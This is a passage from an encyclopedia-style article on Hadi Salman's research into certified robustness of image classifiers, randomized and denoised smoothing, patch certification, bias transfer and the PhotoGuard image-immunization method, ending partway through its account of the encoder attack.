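# Hadi Salman's work on provable robustness of neural networks and PhotoGuard image immunization

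## Salman's career and the 2019 work on provable robustness

Hadi Salman is a machine-learning researcher whose published work centres on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that are optimized to make a model behave in a chosen way. In 2019, Salman and colleagues at Microsoft Research and elsewhere published two papers on proving that no such change, up to a stated size, can alter an image classifier's answer. Salman later worked at MIT on PhotoGuard (2023), which adds such changes to photographs to keep AI image editors from altering the images realistically.

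Salman earned degrees in mathematics and mechanical engineering at the American University of Beirut, finishing in 2016, and then a master's in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. After a summer working on autonomous driving at Uber, he joined Microsoft Research as an AI resident in September 2018 and later became a research engineer there. In 2021 he moved to MIT for a PhD under Aleksander Mądry. His thesis, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently* (Salman, 2023), is dated September 2023, about three months after he joined OpenAI. According to his web page, he is now a research lead there, working on large language models. LebNet (2025), a professional network whose board he joined in August 2025, also says he leads a team. The bibliography dblp includes OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) among his publications.

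### Perturbations and the defences against them

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label from an image's pixel values and returns the label with the highest score. An attacker tries to change the image so that a wrong label scores highest. This would be trivial without a limit, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), which an attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them.

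The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a tiny change increases the loss most. The attacker takes a step in that direction, shrinks the perturbation to the allowed size if it is too large, and repeats. Adversarial training uses this attack as a defence. At every training step, the trainer runs the attack against the model's current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed image and its correct label.

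PGD also works on models other than classifiers, and PhotoGuard later applies it to diffusion models. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. It starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to produce an image. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed representation of the image, then decodes the result into pixels.

Adversarial training was the best of the defences that rest on experiment alone, but it shares their weakness. If PGD fails to fool a model, another attack may still succeed, because the budget contains far more images than anyone can check. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) recount in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that stronger attacks broke most published defences of this type, often soon after researchers had proposed them. A certified defence offers a proof that covers every perturbation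 within the budget, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists.

### The convex relaxation barrier

To certify an image, a verifier has to find the smallest margin by which the correct label's score exceeds every other label's, across all allowed perturbations of the image. If that margin is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. For networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, this problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case efficiently. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give the example of Reluplex, an exact verifier that can take several hours to check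 a single input to a network of 300 neurons.

Faster verifiers give up exactness. Suppose that, within the budget, the input z of some ReLU stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the unit is a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. The verifier replaces that line with the smallest convex region containing it, a triangle described by three inequalities on the output x:

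x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

All three are linear, so the whole network becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But the program also allows outputs that the network cannot produce. With l = −1 and u = 1, a real ReLU outputs 0 at z = 0, while the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.5. The minimum margin over this larger set cannot exceed the true minimum, so a positive result is still a proof, but a negative one leaves the image undecided. The relaxation also gets looser with depth, because the verifier computes each layer's l and u from the relaxed versions of the layers before it.

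By 2019 there were many verifiers of this type, and it was not obvious how they were related. Some, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, push linear bounds through the network layer by layer (the primal view). Others, including an influential method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, work on the dual problem, which assigns a penalty to violating each constraint and searches for the penalties that yield the highest valid lower bound. Salman, Greg Yang, Huan Zhang, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Pengchuan Zhang fitted both families into one framework and proved that the two views of the relaxed problem have the same optimum. They also studied the dual of the original problem, which does not replace each ReLU with a triangle and so could in principle give a tighter bound. For ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common units, its bound equals the one from the best layer-by-layer relaxation. A better algorithm in either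 family could therefore reach this bound faster but could not improve on it.

That result did not show how far the ceiling is from the networks' true robustness. Computing the ceiling exactly means solving linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of each neuron in turn, separately for each image, so the team spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. For comparison, the team also ran PGD, Wong and Kolter's faster greedy bound, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit.

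Two small networks show the range of outcomes. Both classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The team trained ADV-MLP-B by ordinary adversarial training with PGD, and LPD-MLP-B with Wong and Kolter's relaxed bound in the training objective to make the network easy to verify. The figures below give robust error, the share of test images that the network can be made to misclassify by a perturbation of at most 0.1 in l-infinity norm.

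| Network | Error without attack | Lower bound from PGD | Exact solver | Upper bound, best relaxation | Upper bound, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 3.33% | 15.86% | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For ADV-MLP-B, the extra computation lowered the greedy bound by about ten percentage points, to 61.59%, but the exact solver had already shown that the true error is no higher than 34.37%. At least 27 points of the certified error are therefore an artefact of the triangle relaxation. For LPD-MLP-B, the bound is within three points of the exact answer. LPD-MLP-B is also the more robust network, since its true error is at most 14.45%, which is below the lowest value still possible for ADV-MLP-B.

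The barrier matters most for networks trained without verification in mind. Training for verifiability avoids much of it, but the network makes more errors on unperturbed inputs as the perturbation budget grows. When the team trained the same architecture for a budget of 0.3, the relaxation came within half a percentage point of the exact robust error, but the network misclassified 39% of the digits with no attack. Salman and colleagues noted that even very loose bounds can work well in training, and that the limits on verifiers need not severely limit certified networks.

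Salman and his coauthors also listed the sources of looseness in the bounds, each of which suggested a way to tighten them. The framework bounds each neuron separately, so it loses the correlations within a layer. Errors in early bounds carry into later ones. Every ReLU that might be either on or off also adds slack, which a verifier could remove by splitting the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.

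*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) followed within a year. It still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives tighter bounds. For example, suppose a neuron computes the ReLU of a + b − 1, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. At a = 1, b = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows 0.5. The tightest convex region in terms of a and b requires the output to be no larger than either input, which forces it to 0. Describing such a region can take exponentially many inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a linear-time procedure that finds a violated inequality whenever one exists, and the verifier adds only those it needs.

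On the first 1,000 test images for a six-layer MNIST network, the best triangle-based method verified 201 and the new linear-programming method verified 429. A fast variant verified 279, taking under nine seconds per image compared with about fifty for the triangle-based method. kPoly, a rival approach that relaxes several neurons jointly, verified 441. The 2019 barrier was real but applied to one particular relaxation. Getting past it narrowed the gap, but roughly half of the 842 images on which attacks had failed remained undecided.

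Neural network verification has since gained a yearly competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The teams used hardware of equal cost and had to choose their settings before the organizers released the final test sets. Such a competition makes sense only while tools still differ in which problems they can solve and how quickly, as they seem to going into 2026.

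### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 none of these verifiers had scaled to networks that perform well on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by changing the classifier instead of analysing it. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of an image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. A small perturbation to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies that receive each label can change only by a limited amount, however erratically f behaves on any single copy.

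Several groups had proved guarantees of this kind, and in early 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found the tight one. If f returns the top label with probability pA under the noise, and the runner-up with probability pB, then no perturbation of l2 length below R can change g's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28. The difference is about 2.56, and multiplying it by σ/2, or 0.25, gives R of about 0.64.

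Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof that also makes the formula easier to understand. They showed that after Φ⁻¹ converts a label's probability into a position, moving the image by a distance d shifts that position by at most d/σ. An attacker can therefore lower the leading label by at most d/σ and raise the runner-up by at most the same amount. In the example, the two labels start 2.56 apart, so each must move 1.28 before they meet, which requires moving the image by 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

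The guarantee is modest in visual terms. An l2 length of 0.64, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture in three colours, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. Smoothing works for a network of any size or design because the argument does not depend on the internal structure of f.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it from noisy copies of each image (100,000 in these experiments) and uses a cautious lower limit. This caps the radius it can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for pA at the chosen confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or roughly 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the noise hides more of the image and accuracy drops.

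### SmoothAdv

The certificate is only as good as the base classifier's performance on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with noise already added (denoised smoothing, a follow-up from 2020, does without this retraining). Salman and Yang, with Jerry Li, Pengchuan Zhang, Huan Zhang, Ilya Razenshteyn and Sébastien Bubeck, asked whether adversarial training could produce a better f. Their method, SmoothAdv, aims the attack at the smoothed classifier and not at f. One training step runs as follows:

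1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise for the training image, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Add each sample to the image, run f on the noisy copies, and average the probabilities it assigns to the correct label. The average estimates the smoothed classifier's confidence.
3. Take the negative logarithm of that average as the loss, compute its gradient with respect to the image, step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the result back inside an l2 budget. Repeat for a handful of steps with the same noise samples.
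4. Add those noise samples to the finished adversarial image and update f's weights on the resulting noisy copies, with the correct label.

After training, certification follows Cohen and colleagues' procedure unchanged.

The third step averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. An earlier suggestion was to take the logarithm for each noisy copy and then average, but Cohen and colleagues had found attacks of that form ineffective. Suppose an attacker is choosing between two perturbed images and has two noise samples. On the first image, f gives the correct label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01; on the second, 0.4 and 0.4. The smoothed classifier's confidence in the correct label is 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second, so the second is the better attack. The negative log of the average is also higher for the second image, at 0.92 against 0.69. The average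 of the negative logs is higher for the first, at 2.31 against 0.92, because the copy with probability 0.01 dominates the sum. An attacker using it would favor images on which f fails badly on a few noisy copies, even though the smoothed classifier's prediction depends on the vote over all of them.

The two quantities are equal when there is only one noise sample, and the team used one sample when training on ImageNet. The ImageNet gains must therefore come more from running the attack on noisy images at all than from the order of averaging. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the team varied the number of samples, and models trained with more samples tended to have better certified robustness. SmoothAdv attacks on Cohen and colleagues' models also grew stronger with more samples, up to about 128, after which more made no noticeable difference. With one sample,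 SmoothAdv was weaker than plain PGD on the base classifier.

The gains in certified accuracy were large for the time:

| Dataset and l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Pre-training on a shrunken ImageNet, combined with half a million extra unlabelled images, raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 0.5 further, to 63%.

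Each entry is for the best model at that radius. No single ImageNet model achieves both 56% and 28%, and the one that reaches 56% uses σ = 0.25 and certifies nothing at radius 2.0. The ImageNet results come from a subsample of 500 test images, so the increase from 49% to 56% is a difference of 35 images, though the team found an improvement at every radius they tested. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so the expected number of false certificates over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is at most ten. The gain in robustness also lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, from 67% to 65% for the models reported at radius 0.5 and from 44% to 35% for those at radius 3.5.

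SmoothAdv uses the radius formula that Cohen and colleagues had already proved, and Salman and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better base classifiers. Those classifiers were actually harder to fool, not just easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy, which holds against every attack within the radius, was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' models kept under the one attack Salman's team ran against them.

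## Guarantees, skills and faults of pretrained models, 2020 to 2022

SmoothAdv needs a classifier trained from the start on noisy, attacked images, and most people who use image classifiers cannot train one that way. They download a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on a large dataset, or pay to send images to one over the internet. Between 2020 and 2022, Salman and his coauthors published five papers relevant to what these users can rely on. Two are about robustness guarantees, one is about tools for finding out why a model gave its answer, and two are about which strengths and faults a model keeps when a user adapts it to a new task.

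### Denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier does badly under randomized smoothing, because it has never seen heavy noise and its votes scatter over many labels. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier untouched and put a noise-removing network in front of it. The team was Salman, Mingjie Sun, Greg Yang, Ashish Kapoor and Zico Kolter. Their system handles an image as follows:

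1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Pass the noisy copy through the denoiser.
3. Give the cleaned copy to the pretrained classifier and record the label.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, usually thousands of times, and return the most common label.

The radius formula from 2019 still holds if one treats the denoiser and the classifier together as the base classifier, so the certificate covers the combination and not the original model alone. Earlier defences tried to remove attackers' perturbations from images, and stronger attacks broke them. This denoiser only has to remove noise that the system itself added. A bad denoiser shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate remains true.

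The team trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two training objectives. The first, pixel error, measures how far the output is from the clean image. The second, which they called stability, measures whether the classifier gives the denoised copy the same label it gives the clean image. Denoisers trained for stability left strange artefacts in the pictures but produced better certificates. Training for stability from scratch took too much compute on ImageNet, so there the team started with pixel error and then fine-tuned for stability.

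Training for stability requires gradients through the classifier, which only someone with white-box access (access to the model's weights) can compute. A user with black-box access sees only the outputs. For that case, the team trained the denoiser against surrogate classifiers, hoping it would also work with the hidden one. To protect a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, they used the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as surrogates. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images certified for the ResNet-50 at four l2 radii.

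| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser, black-box access | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser, white-box access | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |

Access to the weights made little difference on ImageNet but more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41% with white-box access and 20% without. On ImageNet, not retraining the classifier reduced certified accuracy more than lacking access to its weights did. The denoiser reached a little over half the certified accuracy of retraining at radius 0.5, and only about a fifth at radius 1.5.

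The black-box version needs only the ability to send images to a model, so the team tried it on four commercial services: Azure, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. They made 100 copies of each of 100 ImageNet images, added noise with σ = 0.25 to each copy, denoised it, and sent it to the service, counting the top label as the service's answer. Certified accuracy was higher with the denoisers than with smoothing alone on all four services.

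The number of copies limits the certified radius, as it did in 2019. Even if all 100 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only about 0.933. This gives a radius of about 0.375, so no image could be certified at 0.5. The maximum radius rises to about 0.62 with 1,000 copies and about 0.80 with 10,000. The team confirmed on Azure that 1,000 copies gave better certificates than 100, but a user would have to pay for 1,000 queries per image. A provider can also change the model behind its service at any time, and certificates computed on the old model do not apply to the new one.

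### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman's team chose common denoisers available in 2020 and expected better ones to improve the results. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a better denoiser, a diffusion model made for generating images, without training anything themselves. Sun and Kolter, from the 2020 team, were among the coauthors.

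The only technical step is matching the two kinds of noise. At step t of its training, a diffusion model receives √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where x is the clean image and α shrinks as t grows. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of √((1 − α)/α). The user finds the step at which this equals σ, multiplies the noisy image by √α, and uses the model to estimate the clean image.

The user runs the diffusion model for only one step. The standard process for generating a picture adds a little fresh noise at each step. This makes the result sharper, but each addition destroys some information about the original, which the model replaces with invented detail. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurry single-step estimate than on the sharp picture from the standard process.

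With this pipeline they certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. Their table lists 33% for the 2020 denoisers and 56% for SmoothAdv. The advantage over SmoothAdv shrinks at radius 2.0, where the diffusion pipeline reached 29.5% against 27%, and reverses at 3.0, where it reached 13.1% against 20%. Certifying a radius of 3.0 takes noise with σ = 1.0, which hides most of the picture. The team attributes the drop to the diffusion model, which at that noise level sometimes "hallucinates" an object from another category that the classifier then identifies.

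The jump from 33% to 71.1% came from both the denoiser and a far stronger classifier, which had 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on that dataset alone certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for one pretrained on more data and 41% for the 2020 method, so most of the gain there did not depend on the extra data.

Another CIFAR-10 experiment helps explain why diffusion models denoise so well. The team trained one denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels normally used to train diffusion models. Salman's team had used the first approach, training each denoiser on a single noise level. At σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 60.1% accuracy on images cleaned by the first denoiser and 72.3% on images cleaned by the second.

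### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later papers disagree even about how good the 2022 method is. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 71.1% in the original table but 62% and 64.4% in two tables from 2025, whose compilers used different noise levels and, in one case, a smaller classifier. Figures from different tables therefore cannot settle which method is best. The most useful single table is by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, because it follows the whole line of work on ImageNet:

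| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images but left out the hallucinated ones, so that it would not learn to label a picture a dog when the denoiser had turned the dog into something else. They treated an image as hallucinated if the classifier no longer labeled it correctly. The fine-tuning changed only about 1% of the classifier's parameters. Nearly all the benefit is at the larger radii, where hallucination does the most harm.

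Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead fine-tuned the classifier on the worst cases. They used a PGD-like search to find noise that the denoiser estimates so poorly that the classifier makes mistakes. This applies SmoothAdv's idea of attacking during training to the denoising pipeline. In their ImageNet table, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 62% with no fine-tuning, 68% with fine-tuning on random noise and 74% with their method. At radius 3.0 the figures are 13%, 22% and 29%. They certified only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image, and the six-point lead at 0.5 could easily shrink in a larger test. The 16-point gain over no fine-tuning at 3.0 is harder to attribute to chance.

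DensePure, a 2022 method by Xiao and colleagues, may still be the best available. It denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote among the results. The ImageNet table in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists DensePure at 67.0% and 42.2% at radii 1.0 and 2.0, against 54.3% and 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues. DensePure is also slower, at about 36 minutes per image compared with 26. No table compares it with both of the fine-tuning methods, so it is unclear which method performs best.

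Like the 2019 results, these tables report the best of several models at each radius, but a user has to choose one noise level in advance. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the system choose the level for each image. An attacker could then change the noise level as well as the label, so they use a second smoothed classifier to pick the level, certify a radius within which its pick stays the same, and take the smaller of that radius and the label's certified radius. Their proof adapts the argument about shifting positions that Salman's team gave in 2019, and they have formalized it in the proof-checking language Lean.

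On ImageNet, the adaptive system's results fell between those of two fixed values of σ. It certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% at the smaller radius but nothing at the larger one, while a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 47.8% and 24.0%, respectively.

Computation remains the practical obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image, even without a diffusion model. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy copies with a calculation of how noise spreads through the network. They report savings of nearly tenfold, and up to 494-fold on small devices. But the calculation treats most of the network as linear near the image. Lin and colleagues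 argue that the guarantee still holds, though it now depends on this approximation, which ordinary smoothing does not need.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by building networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. The gap between the top two scores then gives a certified radius in a single pass, with no chance of a false certificate. They scaled this design to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for the earlier network of this type in their table. The design sacrifices ordinary accuracy, which was only 41.0%. It also cannot protect an existing model, because the guarantee comes from the architecture.

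Almost all of this work concerns classification. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion denoising as a plain filter in front of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and measured performance on four tasks. With the smallest version of the model, heavy denoising of clean images lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6% and the retrieval score from 84.5 to 62.0. Across model sizes, depth estimation error grew by up to 57%. Light denoising did no such damage, but the strongest of the three attacks tested still cut classification accuracy to 2.2%. A filter that removes an attacker's perturbation can also remove a protective one, which later became a problem for PhotoGuard.

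### Patches and missing pixels

An l2 budget is a poor description of a patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, which can change the pixels inside one small region in any way but must leave the rest alone. Salman, Saachi Jain, Eric Wong and Aleksander Mądry addressed this threat in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), building on an earlier form of smoothing that hides most of the image instead of adding noise. The classifier predicts a label from one narrow vertical strip at a time, with everything else masked. This is repeated as the strip moves across the image, and the most frequently predicted label becomes the final prediction.

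A patch can influence only the strips that overlap it. If the strips are b pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, at most m + b − 1 strips overlap the patch. For example, an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes if one strip starts at each pixel and strips wrap round at the edge. With strips 19 pixels wide, a 32-by-32 patch, which covers about 2% of the image, can affect at most 50 of those votes. Each changed vote can lower the leader's count by one and raise the runner-up's by one, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe regardless of the patch's position or content. The argument involves no random noise, so the certificate is exact.

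The classifier has to recognize an object from a sliver of the picture, which is difficult. A convolutional network also does as much computation on the masked area as on the visible part. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a token (a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position), and combines information across tokens. It accepts any number of tokens, so the user can drop those that are entirely masked. With squares 16 pixels wide, a 19-pixel-wide strip touches at most three of the 14 columns of squares, leaving no more than 42 of the 196 tokens to process.

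Dropping tokens and streamlining the voting made inference up to a hundred times faster than earlier smoothing methods, though still two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet. Certified robustness to patches improved significantly, and the team judged accuracy on unattacked images to be comparable to that of ordinary models. Earlier certified patch defences had reduced accuracy and speed much more.

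The ability to drop tokens is also useful for debugging. Many tools test which parts of a photograph a classifier relies on by removing a region and measuring how the prediction changes. Pixels can't actually be removed from an image, so the tools usually paint them black, but the black squares can also affect the prediction. Suppose the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when a tool blacks out some grass. The model may have relied on the grass, or the black square may have made the picture look like something else. For example, a photograph covered in black squares starts to resemble a crossword puzzle, which is one of ImageNet's categories.

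Jain, Salman, Wong, Mądry and three colleagues studied this distortion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They found that the common ways of imitating missing pixels bias a model's output, which makes the debugging tools that rely on them misleading. They also found that transformers can avoid this bias and are more reliable to debug in practice, because a user can delete the tokens for a region and the model then computes its answer from the rest. Convolutional networks don't allow this, so their users have reason to distrust explanations that depend on blacked-out pixels.

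### What survives adaptation

Most users adapt a pretrained model to their own task, such as distinguishing bird species. This is called transfer learning. They either keep the network fixed and train a new final layer on its internal features, or fine-tune all its weights on the new data. A natural rule is to start from the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Kapoor and Mądry found that adversarially trained models consistently matched or beat standard ones as starting points for 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object in a picture). This was an exception to the usual rule that models more accurate on ImageNet are better starting points, because adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. One plausible reason is that adversarial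 training discourages a model from relying on faint pixel patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse, leaving features that are more useful on other images.

ImageNet accuracy still matters, and the team treated it as interacting with robustness and network width. "Matched or beat" also means that some tasks gain little. The result concerns accuracy on the new task, so fine-tuning a robust model on ordinary images may not produce a robust classifier.

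In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain, Ilyas, Engstrom, Wong and Mądry (2022) showed that a pretrained model's biases can persist after a user has adapted it, an effect they called bias transfer. They found it in synthetic experiments and in realistic settings, including models pretrained on ImageNet. It could occur even when the new dataset had been deliberately balanced to remove the bias.

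Fine-tuning on clean data does not correct the fault, because it changes only what the new examples penalize. For example, a model may have learned to associate a coloured square in the corner with dogs because its original training photographs happened to contain one. If the new dataset has no coloured squares, the association never causes an error during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does not remove it. It can still cause an error when a later photograph contains such a square. Besides auditing their own dataset, users therefore have to test the finished model on images that contain the suspect feature, which requires some idea of what to suspect.

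Vulnerability to attack can pass to new tasks in much the same way. When Belousov and colleagues trained small task-specific layers on top of DINOv2, the resulting classifier stayed more than 94% accurate on images that were blurred, compressed or turned grey. A PGD attack that changed each pixel value by at most three brightness steps reduced its accuracy to zero. They also found that PGD severely damaged segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval that used the same pretrained model.

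## Perturbations that help: unadversarial objects and PhotoGuard, 2020 to 2023

### Unadversarial objects

If a small change to an image can ruin a classifier's answer, a well-chosen change should also be able to make the right answer more certain. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, tested this idea. The team was Salman, Ilyas, Engstrom, Sai Vemprala, Mądry and Kapoor. They left the model's weights θ alone and, where an attacker would maximize the loss L on an image x with correct label y, looked for the change δ that minimizes it:

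δ = arg min L(θ; x + δ, y), with δ in Δ

Δ is the set of allowed changes, here any pattern, however conspicuous, on a sticker or on the surface of a 3D object. To make a sticker for tigers, the algorithm pastes a random pattern onto photographs of tigers at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern's pixels to lower the loss.

The team printed stickers on an inkjet printer, taped them to household objects and photographed the objects with a phone. A pretrained classifier recognized a toy racing car in 22% of poses without its sticker and 83% with it. Recognition rose less for the other objects, from 67% to 83% for a model plane, 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and 22% to 44% for an eggnog container. These percentages are consistent with 18 photographs per object, which would mean the smaller gains come from three or four photographs each. In fog, a simulated drone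 landed correctly 60% of the time on a standard pad and 100% of the time on an optimized one, according to Microsoft's blog post *Unadversarial examples*.

The method is for people who control the object but not necessarily the model. Salman and colleagues give the example of a road engineer who designs signs for self-driving cars but cannot retrain the cars' software. Similarly, someone posting a photograph online controls its pixels but not the models that other people will run on it.

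### PhotoGuard's threat model and aim

With PhotoGuard, the owner of a photograph uses a perturbation to make an AI editor fail. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) considers someone who downloads a picture of another person, describes the change they want, and has a diffusion model produce a realistic fake. In *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, an article from his department, MIT EECS, Salman warned that altered personal photographs could be used for blackmail and that a faked explosion at a landmark could move financial markets.

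The team (Salman, Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc, Ilyas and Mądry) aimed to make such fakes harder to produce, not impossible. Making them in Photoshop took skill and effort, but diffusion models had removed most of that difficulty. Before posting a photograph, the owner immunizes it by adding a barely visible perturbation that should cause a diffusion model to produce unrealistic edits. A determined forger could still edit the picture by hand. Detection tools and watermarks, by contrast, help people identify fakes that already exist.

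Other researchers had already used perturbations to disrupt image editing by generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. Salman's team applied the idea to diffusion models, which edited images better and took instructions in ordinary language. They released a first version of PhotoGuard in November 2022, before the paper. Gizmodo reported that this version used photographs of the comedians Trevor Noah and Michael Kosta.

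Gizmodo called the technique data poisoning, and PetaPixel's *‘Photoguard’ Stops Your Pictures Being Manipulated by AI* (2023) repeated the term, which is misleading because data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. PhotoGuard works on an already trained model when someone uses it to edit the photograph. It is not designed to stop a company from training on the picture.

### How a latent diffusion model edits a photograph

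The team concentrated on latent diffusion models because all the popular open-source diffusion models were of this type. Such a model edits a photograph x in four stages:

1. An encoder E compresses the photograph into a code, z₀ = E(x). In Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel picture contains about 786,000 numbers and its code about 16,000.
2. The model adds Gaussian noise to the code over a series of steps, zₜ₊₁ = aₜzₜ + bₜεₜ, where εₜ is fresh noise and aₜ and bₜ set how much of the old code and how much noise go into the new one.
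3. A denoising network estimates the noise in the code and removes some of it, then repeats this many times (the team used 100 steps). At every step, the network also receives a numerical representation of the user's prompt, which steers the result towards the description.
4. A decoder D turns the cleaned code back into pixels.

Because the model starts from the noisy code of a photograph and not from pure noise, the result resembles that photograph.

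A user who wants to change only part of a picture also supplies a mask, which marks the region the model may alter. The paper's main example uses a photograph of two men watching a tennis match. The mask covers everything except their heads, and the prompt is "A photo of two men in a wedding." Without immunization, Stable Diffusion produces a plausible wedding photograph with the men's real faces.

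### The encoder attack

The denoising network receives the photograph only as a code, so a perturbation that corrupts the code also corrupts everything that follows. The encoder attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes the photograph's code resemble the code of some unrelated target image, such as a plain grey square:

δ = arg min ‖E(x + δ) − E(grey)‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

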